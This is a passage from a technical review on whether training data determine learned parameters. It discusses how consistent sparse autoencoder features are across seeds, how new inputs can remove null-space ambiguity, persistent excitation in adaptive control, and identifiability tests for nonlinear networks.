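The rows can't be ranked against each other because their criteria differ. Within studies, agreement falls as the dictionary gets wider or k gets larger, and rises with longer training. In the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 8% of features were still unstable (found in at most 5% of other runs) after 10 billion tokens.

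Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) gave the main reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They argue that high consistency is achievable and report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features on Pythia-160M. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and an average of 0.80 leaves room for many poor matches. The average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

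Their theoretical argument uses a uniqueness theorem. If every activation vector is a sum of at most k dictionary directions, the data determine the dictionary, up to order and scale, under three conditions:

- No two different sums of k directions give the same vector. Equivalently, the null space of the dictionary contains no non-zero vector with 2k or fewer non-zero entries.
- The autoencoder reproduces every vector exactly.
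- The data include enough different combinations of features. For a toy dictionary of 16 features with k = 3, the theorem uses 940,800 examples, and the number becomes astronomical for real dictionaries.

Real autoencoders don't reproduce activations exactly, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But on artificial data with known features, autoencoders that enforce a fixed k learned a dictionary with a similarity of 0.97 to the true one.

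Another of their simulations shows that disagreement between runs doesn't always mean error. When the dictionary had 160 places for 80 true features, each run matched the truth well (0.95), but the runs matched each other less well (0.77) because they filled the spare places differently.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that even when the data don't determine individual features, they often determine the subspace those features span. The unstable features of one run span nearly the same subspace as those of another. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The first group reappeared in almost every run and the second in only about a quarter, because the data determined the plane but not the directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

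Some of the agreement between sparse autoencoders probably comes from a shared starting point rather than from the data. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, and they suspect that this is why another team matched features across layers so successfully. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of matching features rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already good with 5 million. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both autoencoders had the same initial weights, so the shared start may have contributed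 to the matches.

A penalty can also raise the fraction of features that are shared. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small squared penalty, and this fraction rose from under 2% to about 35% of live features. But only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained live in one such model, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Steering with the surviving features succeeded about twice as often, at least among those with a valid explanation, so they were not merely a convention.

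A feature can have a convincing explanation without being stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most features did not reappear, but their automatic explanations could still score highly. Lim and colleagues offer a check that takes less compute. Their classifier uses six statistics from a single run, and it ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. However, it must first be trained on features already labelled using several seeds, and all their seeds used the same data order, which probably makes matches easier to find.

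The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also treats consistency as desirable, but as less important than whether a decomposition describes the network's actual mechanism. That seems right, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary dictionary would be perfectly consistent.

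### Adding data that break the dependence

The most informative test is to collect new data. Suppose a new item contains only "Hong", so its input is (1, 0), and its target is 0.3. The old item requires w1 + w2 = 1 and the new one requires w1 = 0.3, so the weights must be 0.3 and 0.7. Training on both items reaches these values from any starting weights. Training on the new item alone would not, because a model at (2.5, −1.5) would move to (0.3, −1.5) and get the old item wrong.

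A new input raises the rank by one if it has a non-zero part in the current null space, and otherwise leaves the rank unchanged. **Removing a q-dimensional null space therefore takes at least q new inputs, and q are enough if each raises the rank**, as q perpendicular null-space directions would. Determining a single combination c·w takes only one new input, which can be c itself.

Inputs that have only a small component in the null space are a poor choice. If each word's feature can take fractional values, the input (1, 0.9) also determines both weights, but noise of size 0.1 in its target causes an error of about 1 in w1, compared with 0.1 for the input (1, 0).

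New data can mislead if the weighted sum is the wrong form of model. With exactly q new inputs, the model can fit every new target, so a good fit is no evidence that the form is right. One more input provides a check. If the form is right, an item with only "Kong" should have a target of about 0.7. If the target is 0 instead, the two words probably interact in a way that a weighted sum can't represent. The necessary input may also be impossible to obtain, and for the freedoms built into softmax and hidden layers, no such input exists.

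### Persistent excitation

An adaptive controller estimates the unknown parameters of a machine while running it. Engineers who design these controllers have a condition for when the incoming data are varied enough to determine those parameters. In the simplest case, the machine's output at time t is φ(t)·θ, where φ(t) lists the measured signals and θ the true parameters. The controller corrects its estimate in proportion to the prediction error times φ(t), which is gradient descent on a stream of examples.

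The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every direction h of length 1 and every starting time t,

**the integral of (φ(τ)·h)² from t to t + T is at least α**

This amounts to applying the singular-value test to every time window with the same lower limit. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) gives an equivalent definition and the classical result that the parameter errors converge to zero under this condition.

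Without this condition, a controller can work perfectly with the wrong parameters. *Adaptive Control* (2024) illustrates the problem with a constant input. Suppose a machine follows the rule

next output = a × current output + b × input,

with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. If the input stays at 1, the output settles at 1, and the signals are always (1, 1), just like the items with both "Hong" and "Kong". The data fix only a + b = 1, so a controller with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 makes perfect predictions. If the input drops to 0, the next output is 0.5, but this controller predicts 0.9. An input that varies like a sine wave would have exposed the difference. Good control can make the problem worse, because a machine held steady produces little of the variation that would identify its parameters.

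*Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves an adaptive-control counterpart of the split into row space and null space. The error in the excited part of the controller's parameters converges to zero, and the error in the unexcited part doesn't change. In *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020), several robots carry a load together and track a path more and more accurately, but no path lets their signals excite every robot's parameters. Under suitable conditions, only the average of the robots' parameter errors converges to zero.

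The excitation doesn't always have to last. *Integral Concurrent Learning* (2015) describes a controller whose estimates reach the true parameters after a limited period of sufficient excitation, because it keeps using the data recorded during that period.

### Which tests work for nonlinear networks?

The singular-value test remains exact for a network's first layer and for a last layer trained on fixed hidden representations. For the whole network, one can apply the test with each training input replaced by the gradient of its prediction with respect to all the weights. The null space of these gradients contains the weight directions that leave the training predictions unchanged to first order.

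This approximation holds only near the current weights. For the small network with prediction a·b·x and a training input of 1, the gradient with respect to (a, b) is (b, a). The free direction is therefore (1, −1) at (1, 1) but (2, −0.5) at (2, 0.5). At (0, 0), the gradient is zero, so every direction looks free, but moving along (1, 1) changes the prediction.

Trained weights should exactly match their initial values only in the first layer, along directions that no training input covers, and only under plain gradient descent. Elsewhere, the gradient directions change during training, so there is no fixed null space in which the weights should keep their initial values.

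Any network can be retrained, but disagreement between runs no longer proves that the data leave something undetermined. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so researchers have to match units before comparing weights, or compare predictions instead. Training can also end at different local optima even if a single best solution exists, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain the disagreement between their autoencoders. Agreement is no more conclusive than in a linear model. It supports what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, but does not show that the network has found the true factors behind the data. In their autoencoder experiments, the degree of agreement depended on the regularization.

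New data are still the best way to find out how a network behaves on a given kind of input. But the dimension of a null space no longer gives the number of examples needed, and the order of training can matter. In Yang and Park's experiment with cities, adding the missing relations after pretraining didn't repair the model's predictions. So a researcher who suspects such a gap should also train a new network with the missing data included from the start.
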